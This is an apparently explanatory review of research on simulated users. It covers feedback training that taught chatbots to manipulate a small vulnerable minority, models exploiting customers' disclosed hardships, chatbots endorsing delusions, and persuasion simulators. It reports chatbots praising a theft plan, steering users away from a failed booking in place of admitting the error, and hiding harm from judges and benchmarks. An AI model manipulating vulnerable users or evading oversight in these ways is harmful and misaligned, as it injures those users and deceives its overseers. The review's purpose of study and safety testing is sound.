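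Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. At first, almost none of its behaviour was problematic, apart from some replies in the advice setting. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated pharmacist with a scratch-card habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more cards. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful, so the result doesn't depend on one small model.

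### When only 2% of users are gameable

Few people in therapy would reward encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues also mixed simulated patients who would ("gameable" patients) with others who would not. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients while still giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

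The chatbot had learned to rely on the background notes. A chatbot trained this way advised against methamphetamine when it was asked, without any notes, whether someone should try it. It recommended the drug when the notes contained only two traits, dependence on the therapist's guidance and a tendency to treat the therapist's words as absolute truth.

A note that describes a patient as gullible is a strong hint, so the researchers also tried weaker ones, with half of the patients gameable. In one version there were no notes, but the patient's message made it fairly clear whether the patient was gameable. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. When the messages revealed little, it struggled to distinguish the patients after one message but did so easily after two.

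In another version, both kinds of patient opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their reactions. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable patients and 20% of those with the others. In the last version, the only difference was whether a patient liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit the patients who liked red. A chatbot can therefore learn to target users by any feature that reliably accompanies gameability, even one that has nothing to do with weakness.

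### Why rarity gives little protection

If a chatbot doesn't treat all users alike, even 2% of them can matter a lot to a training process that averages over everyone.

Suppose manipulation raises the rating by $G$ with gameable users and lowers it by $L$ with all others, and let $p$ be the share of gameable users. A chatbot that manipulates everyone gains on average

$$pG - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive only if

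$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If $G$ is 1.0 and $L$ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or one user in six. At 2%, the average change is 0.02 − 0.196 = −0.176, so training would discourage manipulation.

A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart manipulates only the gameable users and loses nothing by behaving well with everyone else. Its average gain is $pG$, which is positive at any share of gameable users above zero, so the threshold no longer applies.

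Real cues would lie between these extremes. If the chatbot manipulates a share $a$ of gameable users and wrongly manipulates a share $b$ of the others, its average gain is

$$apG - b(1-p)L.$$

The table uses the 75% and 20% from the version with identical opening messages to show how this changes the result.

| Gameable share | Manipulates everyone | Manipulates 75% and 20% | Tells them apart perfectly |
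|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.400 | +0.355 | +0.500 |
| 1 in 6 | 0 | +0.092 | +0.167 |
| 10% | −0.080 | +0.039 | +0.100 |
| 2% | −0.176 | −0.024 | +0.020 |

Even this imperfect reading of users lowers the share of gameable users at which manipulation becomes worthwhile for the chatbot from one in six to about one in twenty. If only 2% of users are gameable, this approach is no longer worthwhile, but the chatbot could manipulate only the users with the clearest cues. By the same formula, that is worthwhile once a cue is about ten times as common among gameable users as among others. If only one user in a thousand is gameable, the cue has to be 200 times as common. Rarity therefore protects gameable users only when their messages look much like everyone else's.

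A model must also encounter gameable users often enough in training to learn from them. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round. If 2% of users were gameable, a random sample of that size would contain about three on average, and 4% of rounds would contain none. If 0.1% were gameable, 85% of rounds would contain none. But even at that lower share, a company that trained on a million rated conversations would have about a thousand with gameable users, so this condition does little to reduce the risk for a popular chatbot.

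The chatbot also has to produce a manipulative reply by chance before training can reward it. Openly harmful replies from a safety-trained model may be very rare, but slightly more approving ones are common. If each round favours the more approving replies, the chatbot can reach extreme behaviour in small steps, which would explain why it took only a few rounds.

The harm is also hard to find when gameable users are rare. If the chatbot targets only the 2% of users who are gameable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. After training with 2% gameable patients, the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

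### Why safety data and judges fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two methods to prevent this. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round, up to three quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at those scores would have underestimated the problem.

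They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. Depending on the version, they gave this judge a general instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, or used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. This could happen if the highest-rated of the remaining conversations were still a little more approving than average, so that each round pushed the chatbot in the same direction.

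In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The judge could see the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding errors as deception, but it often did not veto this subtler steering.

Later evidence suggests that general-purpose judges are poorly suited to the task. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise sales talk that exploits something a customer has disclosed. Commercial and open models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Small models trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message. A specially trained filter might therefore do better than GPT-4o-mini did, although these detectors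 were less accurate on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training.

A 2026 follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, qualifies the finding about safety training. It reuses the therapy, advice and politics settings with gameable users, one of whom "would like to drink and is looking for a reason to justify it". It reports that safety training could increase or reduce the harm that emerged, depending on the design of the environment. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works in one simulated setting will work in another.

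### From gameable users to real ones

Whether these results say anything about real users depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Some real people give good ratings to replies that harm them.
2. Their messages or reactions distinguish them from other users.
3. Assistants can read those cues.
4. Developers train on ratings from enough of these people, without safeguards that stop the harm.

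Therefore, training on user feedback will teach assistants to manipulate vulnerable people.

The simulated users reward harm because the prompt makes them, so their ratings only reflect what the researchers put in. But nobody told the chatbot to manipulate these users or to spare the other 98%, and its earlier training opposed manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that if such users exist and are recognisable, this kind of training can teach a chatbot to find them.

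There is only partial evidence that people reward harmful replies. In the experiments on flattery, people rated sycophantic answers somewhat higher, though ratings fell when the flattery became too obvious. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. Williams and colleagues cite research in which models trained on people's judgments learned to mislead those people about whether answers were correct.

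None of these studies had a person in crisis rate encouragement to steal. Someone who followed that advice might well be furious a month later, but this kind of training uses immediate ratings. It is unknown how many people would approve at the time, and the 2% figure is an assumption rather than an estimate. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority is enough. That is a good reply given the arithmetic above, but it makes the argument depend more heavily on the cues.

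The cues that mark users as gameable are the weakest part of the simulation. Claude wrote every user's background from a pair of instructions, so gameable users may have resembled one another far more than gullible people do. Real susceptibility may also vary with the time of day and the topic, and someone who is careful about money may be easy to manipulate about a former partner. The version with identical opening messages partly addresses this problem, because the chatbot had to identify gameable users from their reactions. But a prompted model also wrote those reactions, and it probably held to its assigned wish more consistently than a person would. No study appears to have measured how well real users' messages predict whether they will reward manipulation. By the earlier arithmetic, a useful cue would have to be about ten times as common among the vulnerable 2% as among other users.

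There is much better evidence that assistants can recognize a cue when one is present. Jiang and colleagues asked 15 models to advise a customer choosing between two options, such as a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and recorded which one each model recommended. Then, in instructions hidden from the customer, they told the model to steer the customer to the other option. Each customer disclosed either a vulnerability ("Money is extremely tight for me right now") or its opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now"). The researchers counted how often the model used the disclosure as a reason to take the option it was promoting.

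The comparison has to be between the two kinds of customer, since a model can also exploit wealth or calm. If $e$ is the share of replies that exploit the disclosure, the targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}}).$$

Across nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these two weaknesses. Customers who said they didn't understand the product were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to understand it, and having nobody to ask made no difference.

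Nobody had trained these models to exploit customers, so they had the ability before any reward. The exceptions also support this. GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited the control group, and advised one of them against paying for the seat it was supposed to sell. It evidently detected the cue and held back because of it. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed the hidden goal. Newer models are not uniformly better, however. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model tested, had effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money.

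The study's customers stated their vulnerability in a plain sentence, which many real people wouldn't do. The customers also never replied, so the results show what the assistants attempted but not whether those attempts would work.

How realistic the training is depends partly on company practice. Williams and colleagues cite chatbot makers that already learn from user feedback, but a company would normally combine such ratings with other signals and filters. The simulated conversations used in training also lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The experiment therefore supports a warning that training on user feedback can lead to harm, but gives little basis for predicting how often it will.

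Despite these doubts, gameable users can help detect an assistant that has learned to manipulate a small minority of people. Such an assistant passes the test if every simulated user responds like the typical person, because none of them rewards manipulation. This is a reason to include a few gameable users even when nobody knows how common such people are, provided that the developer reports their results separately.

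### Simulated patients in safety tests

A second group of researchers simulates vulnerable users to test finished chatbots, not to train them. Like attempted fraud, such tests would be hard to justify on real people, so *CogManip* (2026), a test of psychological manipulation, had a model play the human user. Tests with simulated suicidal or delusional users became common after journalists reported that some people's delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots.

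The simplest tests use prepared scripts. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) contains 16 cases of 12 turns each, based on themes from such reports. Each of eight themes has an explicit and an implicit version. Judge models score whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, whether it enables harm, and whether it suggests help.

Other tests let a model write the user's side. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) pairs a mental health condition with something the user wants from the chatbot, and also includes control users. One simulated user with depression "gradually tries to turn the AI into their primary emotional support", another hides how serious the symptoms are, and a user with psychosis wants the chatbot to confirm that they are being watched. But some simulated patients have instructions to push the chatbot towards validating a belief, with the stated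 goal of testing whether it does. Someone with depression has no such goal, so these users may press harder, or more skilfully, than patients would. This makes them more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often patients would meet them.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) varies delusion and distress separately in matched conversations to distinguish a chatbot's response to one from its response to the other. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds its simulated users from people's Reddit histories instead of descriptions, and infers their vulnerability from the communities they posted in and the wording of their posts. This ties the simulated users to real people, but posting in a forum is not a diagnosis. The study measures delusion-related language and makes no claim about strength of belief.

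### Checks by clinicians and against real transcripts

Clinicians can check whether the simulated patient in these tests behaves like a patient and whether the chatbot's scores are sensible. A good result on one check is not evidence for the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) concerns the scoring. Its judge models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, and sympathy for the user's fear doesn't count as validation. Clinician annotators also helped validate the framework with depressed and psychotic users, whereas *AI Psychosis* leaves clinician-rated checks to future work.

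To check the portrayal, researchers could compare simulated patients with real ones, or at least with experts who know such patients well. *SimAI* (2026) simulates vulnerable users with models of how psychological states affect one another. The chatbot failures it found resembled those found when psychologists played such users. This is encouraging, but the simulated users may still behave differently from the ones the psychologists played, since a chatbot that endorses any delusion will fail with both. *SimAI* leaves open whether its findings carry over to expert role-play and natural conversations.

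*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts instead. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots supplied their conversations. The researchers selected 589 stretches, replayed each to newer models and had a judge model look for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, in 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, and in 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The first drop is partly due to the researchers having picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved badly. All the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still showed some of the behaviours.

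The transcripts also show a weakness of short scripts. When Moore and colleagues placed 350 earlier messages before the stretch, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A 12-turn test would not reach that stage. A simulated user could talk for longer, but personas fall out of character over long conversations, so a simulated patient might recover without any help from the chatbot.

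Moore and colleagues doubt that simulated tests can easily produce conversations like these, which grew out of each person's circumstances. But their own method takes the user's next message from the transcript whatever the new model writes, so it can't show how the person would react to a chatbot that gently challenged a delusion. Prepared scripts have the same problem. Only a simulated user that reacts can show whether a belief would have grown or faded, and nobody has yet compared these reactions with those of real patients.

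## Building simulated users that resist as people do

Researchers have tried four ways to give simulated users realistic resistance to persuasion. The methods differ in how much of the opinion change they leave to the language model.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the language model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for stubbornness or open-mindedness | A sentence or a level in the prompt | Whether and how far the stance moves |
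| Personas from human belief networks | One real opinion related to the topic | The opinion on the topic itself, and any later change |
| Training on real users' conversations | Examples of what people wrote and did | Everything, but with habits learned from people |
| A belief state outside the model | A rule that calculates the new stance | How to read each message and word each reply |

### Telling a model how stubborn to be

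The cheapest method is a line in the prompt, like the confirmation-bias instructions that kept simulated groups from converging in 2023. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested a finer control. Their prompts contain a "belief box", which lists the target's beliefs with a strength from 1 to 5, and an open-mindedness level, also from 1 to 5. If $v$ is the strength of a belief, $a$ the force of an argument and $\lambda$ the target's open-mindedness (here between 0 and 1), the new strength should be

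$$v' = v + \lambda a.$$

No program calculates this. The model reads the debate and estimates the result.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 (a smaller open model) and GPT-4o-mini a position on 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance agent had acted in bad faith, and then showed them the opposing argument. All three models changed their position more often at higher instructed levels of persuadability, as intended, but the size of the effect differed between models. In four-round debates against one opponent, Phi-4 gave up its position 35% of the time at the highest level, Llama did so 15% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini never did.

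Adding opponents also had mixed effects. With four opponents instead of one, Phi-4's rate rose to 47% and Llama's fell to 8%. On exam questions, three opponents changed fewer of every model's answers than one did, yet Bilgin and colleagues count their hypothesis about peer pressure as supported. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear which level, if any, matches a typical person. A developer with human data could choose the level that gives the right average, but would have to choose again for every model and probably for every kind of question.

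*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives simulated users more detailed instructions based on psychological research. One kind of target holds a firm belief and needs evidence, while another has tied the position to their identity and needs a way to save face. The others resist pressure however good the argument is, or have conflicting motives. Commands and repetition make these targets more resistant. These instructions describe resistance better than a level from 1 to 5 does. But the research doesn't establish how often each kind occurs or how far each would move, and the simulation still depends on the model following the instructions.

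### One related opinion instead of a biography

A person's opinions are hard to predict from age, job and personality, but easier to predict from their other opinions. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 disputed claims on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions whose answers vary together, had sorted the claims into nine groups. One group covered supernatural claims, such as those about ghosts, and another covered partisan claims, such as those about gun control. The researchers built a digital twin of each person, told it that person's opinion on one claim, and asked for its opinions on others. The table gives the average error in steps on the scale.

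| What the twin knew | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Demographics and an opinion from another group | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and an opinion from the same group | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

When Chuang and colleagues also stated each opinion in reverse ("certainly false" that the opposite holds), GPT-3.5's error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41, so the twins were not just copying the number in their prompt.

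But the improvement was uneven. A related opinion halved GPT-3.5's error on supernatural claims, from 2.58 to 1.26, but reduced its error on partisan claims only from 1.41 to 1.34. Persuasion researchers mostly study political opinions, where the method helped least. Asking people directly about the topic under discussion also takes only one question, and it gives the twin the person's real starting stance.

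The study measured opinions at one moment and did not try to change them. Human belief networks might still help simulate persuasion, since psychologists have found that changing one belief can shift related ones. A researcher could check whether the same happens in a twin.

### Learning from real customers

In DEBATE, training the model itself reduced the excess agreement in simulated groups. Other researchers have trained models on conversations that ended in a real decision. The reason, according to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), is that a sales agent that learns from simulated customers who don't resist sales pressure will learn tactics that real customers ignore or punish.

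In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on 8,040 conversations between merchants' customer-service agents and users of a mobile app. Customers decided whether to hand over their contact details, and 51% of real customers in the test conversations did. General models prompted to play those customers did so between 6% and 80% of the time, depending on the model, and models made for role-play only 10% to 26% of the time.

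Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each customer message for the customer's intention to go ahead. The simulator first learned to imitate the messages and scores, then talked to a fixed assistant and was rewarded for ending with the same intention as the real customer and for getting there by a similar path. The comparison of paths allows for differences in pace, so simulated scores of 2, 4, 5 match real scores of 2, 2, 4, 5, apart from a penalty for the shorter conversation. The larger version beat the strongest alternative by 11.4 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and falsely predicted conversions. Human judges could hardly tell its conversations from real ones.

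The reward also gives less credit to paths on which the intention barely changes, which stops the simulator from learning to keep it constant. But some real customers' intentions probably do barely change, and if the reduction applies to them too, training would make their simulated versions too changeable. Claude also read the whole conversation before scoring it, so its scores for early messages may reflect an outcome that the customer had not yet reached.

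*MIMESIS* (2026), another simulator trained on user behaviour, shows that such training can make simulated users more realistic but can also exaggerate their traits. In one conversation, a person learning English accepted the assistant's corrections and carried on chatting. MIMESIS did the same, while three general models pointed out real errors in the corrections. In another, a shopper questioned a request for personal information and then provided it. MIMESIS also hesitated, unlike the general models, but it could take the hesitation further than the shopper had.

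### How people's stances moved from message to message

Recorded conversations show what people wrote and did, but not what they believed at each point. Moore and colleagues built an online platform, PersuasionTrace, to record those beliefs. An American participant rates a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which is allowed to lie, argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or lower and against it otherwise. In most conditions, GPT-5 sends four messages, and the participant rates the claim again after each one.

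The published analyses cover 255 conversations. People changed their stance more than a control group did when they discussed a set claim (32 people), a decision from their own lives (106) or a claim in a spoken conversation (24). The control group had only nine people.

The message-by-message finding comes from the other 84 people, who all discussed "Social media are making people stupid". Of these, 44 barely moved, and 40 moved a long way early and then drifted partly back. The average shift across all 84, about 23 points towards the persuader's side, is typical of neither group. The researchers had set their clustering program to produce two groups, so the result doesn't show that there are exactly two kinds of people.

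People who changed their views a lot had usually heard more emotional appeals. In the conversations about a set claim, appeals to the speaker's credibility were associated with smaller changes, as they were in 750 debates from an earlier study. These are correlations with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, and Moore and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

### A target with beliefs outside the language model

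Moore and colleagues also built a simulated target whose beliefs are probabilities in a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram with arrows from each belief to those it affects, plus tables of how likely each belief is given the ones that lead to it. When the probability of one belief changes, the simulation recalculates the others with ordinary arithmetic.

They built a network for each of 27 claims. Gemini 3 Flash proposed four beliefs that would explain why people agree or disagree with the claim. For a basic income, one was that income without work requirements greatly reduces the labour supply, which is Dana's objection. A version of Llama 3.1 8B then estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult was to give each of the 32 combinations of true and false answers to the claim and its four beliefs. The network's probabilities came from these estimates, so the links between beliefs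 come from a language model, whereas Chuang and colleagues took theirs from a survey.

Each simulated target starts with a belief in the claim and one of three temperaments, which makes it responsive only to reasons, only to emotion or only to credibility. Each message from the persuader then goes through three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 mini splits the message into at most five separate arguments. It scores each for its direction, its relevance to each belief, and its use of reason, emotion and credibility.
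2. A fixed formula turns the scores into new probabilities.
3. GPT-5.4 mini receives the new beliefs and writes the target's reply.

A polite reply therefore can't change the target's stance, since the stance comes from the second step.

In the formula, $s$ is how strongly an argument supports the persuader's side (from 0 to 1), $r$ its relevance to a belief, and $\phi$ its force on this particular target. The program calculates

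$$f = \frac{\phi}{3}\,r, \qquad u = 2(s-0.5), \qquad \text{LR} = \begin{cases} 1+fu & \text{if } u>0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1+f|u|} & \text{if } u<0, \end{cases}$$

and uses LR, the likelihood ratio, to make the belief more or less probable.

### One argument in numbers

Suppose Dana's network contains a single belief, that most people would keep their jobs if they had a basic income. She thinks this is 30% likely. Her support for the policy is 0.6 if the belief is true and 0.2 if it is false, so her stance is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32 out of 100.

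The chatbot says, "In the pilot scheme, most recipients kept their jobs." Suppose GPT-5.4 mini gives this 0.9 for support, 0.9 for relevance, 0.8 for reason and 0 for emotion and credibility. Dana responds only to reasons. If $\phi$ is the sum of each appeal's score times her susceptibility to it, then $\phi = 0.8$, and

$$f = \frac{0.8}{3}\times 0.9 = 0.24, \qquad u = 0.8, \qquad \text{LR} = 1 + 0.24\times 0.8 = 1.192.$$

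The program multiplies the probability of each combination in which the belief is true by 1.192, then rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Most would keep their jobs | Supports a basic income | Before | Multiplied | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 0.180 | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| True | No | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.135 |
| False | Yes | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.132 |
| False | No | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.530 |

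Dana's belief that people would keep working rises from 30% to 34%, and her stance rises from 32 to 33.5. Four equally strong arguments would bring her stance to about 39. An argument can also bear on the policy itself, which would add another multiplication to the calculation.

If the chatbot only repeats that everyone should receive a basic income, it offers no reason, emotion or credibility, so $\phi$ is 0, LR is 1, and Dana's opinion doesn't change.

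### How the Bayesian target performed

Moore and colleagues compared this target with an ordinary prompted model and with a prompted model that could also see the beliefs in the network. The last three rows of the table use a scale where 0.01 is one point out of 100.

| Test | Bayesian target | Ordinary model | Model shown the beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
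| Difference between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | |
| Excess movement under a repeating persuader | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | |
| Replay error | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores after reading the messages and the beliefs reported during the conversations. Its scores separated the Bayesian target and the people from the two prompted models by about 15 points, so it detected a real difference. But no human judges checked the scores, so they measure human-likeness only by GPT-5.4's standard. The comparison also uses 50 conversations of each kind, but the paper lists only 32 in the human group from which it supposedly sampled.

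In the for-against test, a persuader argues for a claim with one copy of a target that starts near 0, and against it with another copy that starts equally near 100. The test compares how far the two copies move. A model shown the beliefs about felons' right to vote went from 1 to 93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at 99 when GPT-5 argued against. A target this lopsided would be a poor test of persuaders. But real people may also be easier to move in one direction on some claims, and the researchers did not measure this, so the target with the smallest difference isn't necessarily the most human.

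The repeated-claim test compares how far the target moves for the persuader that only restates the claim with how far it moves for GPT-5. The ordinary model moved 7.6 points further for the repeater. In one case, on whether governments should be able to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved it 0.3 points and the repeater moved it 89. The Bayesian target moved 6.9 points less for the repeater than for GPT-5.

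This result mostly confirms the design. The instructions tell GPT-5.4 mini not to count a mere assertion as reasoning, and the formula ignores an argument without any appeal. Real people were never tested against the repeater, but they are probably not quite as immune, since repetition raised participants' truth ratings in the experiment by Griffin and colleagues.

Replay error is the closest the study comes to testing individuals. The researchers started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of another participant who had begun with similar ones. They averaged the errors for the claim, for the related beliefs and for the changes in those beliefs. The best and worst simulators' average errors differ by 0.0025, a quarter of a point out of 100, and all the data concern the claim about social media. Moore and colleagues treat the result as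 a pilot signal. All three simulators had a lower error than the human comparison, but that comparison is easy to beat.

The choice of target also changed the ranking of persuaders. The Bayesian target dropped the repeater from near the top to last place and made Gemini 3.1 Pro look much less persuasive than it did with the other two targets. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each target, so the rankings are unlikely to differ by chance. At least some of the targets must therefore be wrong, but we can't tell which is right without a human ranking of the same persuaders.

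The Bayesian target fits the human records poorly in two ways. Its formula lets credibility only help a persuader or have no effect, but in the conversations with people, higher credibility went with smaller changes in stance. The target's stance also moves back only if part of a message counts against the persuader's side, whereas the people who moved a lot drifted back while GPT-5 was still arguing for the same side. Nothing in the formula makes a target reconsider.

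### Stubbornness as a number

Akbar and colleagues also keep the opinion outside the language model, but as a single probability with one setting for stubbornness, $\kappa$. This setting acts like a number of past observations, so at $\kappa = 4$ the starting opinion counts as much as four messages. Older messages lose 30% of their weight each time a new one arrives, but the starting opinion keeps its full weight.

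If the reading model scores every message as $e$, the opinion after $t$ messages is

$$b_t = \frac{\kappa b_0 + m_t e}{\kappa + m_t}, \qquad m_t = 1 + 0.7 + \dots + 0.7^{\,t-1}.$$

Suppose Dana starts at 30 out of 100 and hears four arguments, each scored at 0.9.

| Stubbornness | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 68 | 71 | 73 |
| 4 | 42 | 48 | 51 | 53 |
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 37 | 38 |

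The researchers' estimates of stubbornness from the simulated conversations were close to the value they had set, though usually lower (25 to 30 for a setting of 32). One cause is that passing messages through two language models slightly distorts them. The researchers also had to correct the reading models for overconfidence, using one person's scores for 100 model-written messages.

In groups of 20, the setting produced the patterns that mathematical theory predicts. Very pliable members came to agree, and stubborn camps kept disagreeing. When a committed minority never changed its opinion, the majority moved steadily further as the minority grew from 5% to 40%. Experiments with people have instead found tipping points, where a minority has little effect until it reaches a critical size. Akbar and colleagues point out that their formula cannot produce a tipping point. The smooth curve therefore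 reflects an assumption in the formula and is not a finding about society.

Prescribed dynamics show what would follow if people updated their opinions by a given rule. This is useful for exploring the rule's consequences and for keeping a persona from drifting, but it is not evidence about people. Akbar and colleagues say that their simulations are not predictions of human opinion change.

The rule could become evidence if the settings came from people. After the first message, the formula gives

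$$\kappa = \frac{e-b_1}{b_1-b_0}.$$

If the real Dana moves from 30 to 42 after an argument scored at 0.9, her stubbornness is 0.48/0.12 = 4. The rule then predicts ratings of 48, 51 and 53 after each of the next three equally strong arguments, and these predictions can be checked against her actual ratings. PersuasionTrace collects ratings of this kind. The rule would probably fail for many of the 40 people who moved a lot, because it predicts a steady rise as long as the arguments stay equally strong. Belief Engine, a related system that Akbar and colleagues cite, does use human trajectories in its evaluation.

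### Testing on new people, topics and persuaders

A simulator can match the data it was built from and still fail on new people, topics or persuaders, so validation has to vary all three. None of these projects has varied all three when testing changes of opinion.

| Simulator | New people | New topics | New persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness prompts | No human data | No human data | No human data |
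| Belief-network personas | Partly, since the same people supplied the network | Yes, for fixed opinions | No persuasion |
| TRACER | Yes | Yes, unseen scenarios | No, the same assistant throughout |
| DEBATE fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No, ordinary discussion partners |
| Bayesian-network target | Yes, it learned from none of the participants | Only one claim in the replay test | No, people faced only GPT-5 |
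| Akbar and colleagues' belief layer | No human data | No human data | No human data |

Chuang and colleagues set the best example of testing on new people and topics, with one test of their DEBATE twins on groups absent from training and another on topics absent from training. A stricter test would hold out groups and topics together. The sample also has to be large enough. The replay test had 84 people, about a ninth of the number needed per group to show that two effects agree within 3 points.

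Testing with new persuaders matters most, because simulated targets are mainly used to compare and train persuaders. Chen and colleagues used TRACER to rank models as marketing agents, but the real customers had only talked to the company's own assistant. No one has tested whether those customers would respond to the other models as TRACER does. A good test would include weak persuaders, such as the repeater and untrained volunteers, as well as strong ones, and would have people rate their stance after every message.

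The test should also include a persuader trained against the simulator, because training tends to expose weaknesses. The Bayesian target's obvious weakness is repetition. It resists a bare claim, but GPT-5.4 mini's instructions don't tell it to discount a reason that the target has already heard. If one message contained the pilot-scheme argument in five different wordings, and each counted as a separate argument of the same strength, Dana's stance would rise from 32 to 40. After four such messages it would reach 57, all because of a single fact. A real person would have lost patience long before that. Evaluators could find such weaknesses by training a persuader against the target and then trying its harmless tactics on volunteers.

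### Who else could use a realistic target

A target that responds as people do is also useful for practising manipulation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend limits on permitted strategies, human oversight and tests for deception whenever someone uses such a target to optimise a persuader. They have released the simulator's code under a licence that allows almost any use, so these safeguards depend on whoever downloads it.

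*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* already has a set-up in which the persuader can be a model in training and must work out from the conversation alone which kind of resistance it faces. The same skill would help both counsellors talking to people reluctant to stop smoking and fraudsters talking to people reluctant to pay.

The danger added by a realistic simulated user depends on who has it. A company with millions of users can already learn from their reactions, so a simulator gives it speed and privacy more than new knowledge. A small group without users gains much more, because it could rehearse a scam thousands of times without alerting any victims. But safety testers also lack people they may practise manipulation on, and they can't tell whether a chatbot is dangerous if the simulated user is unrealistic. Sharing the simulator only with vetted testers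 and publishing the results would preserve much of the benefit, though outside researchers would find it harder to check the simulator.
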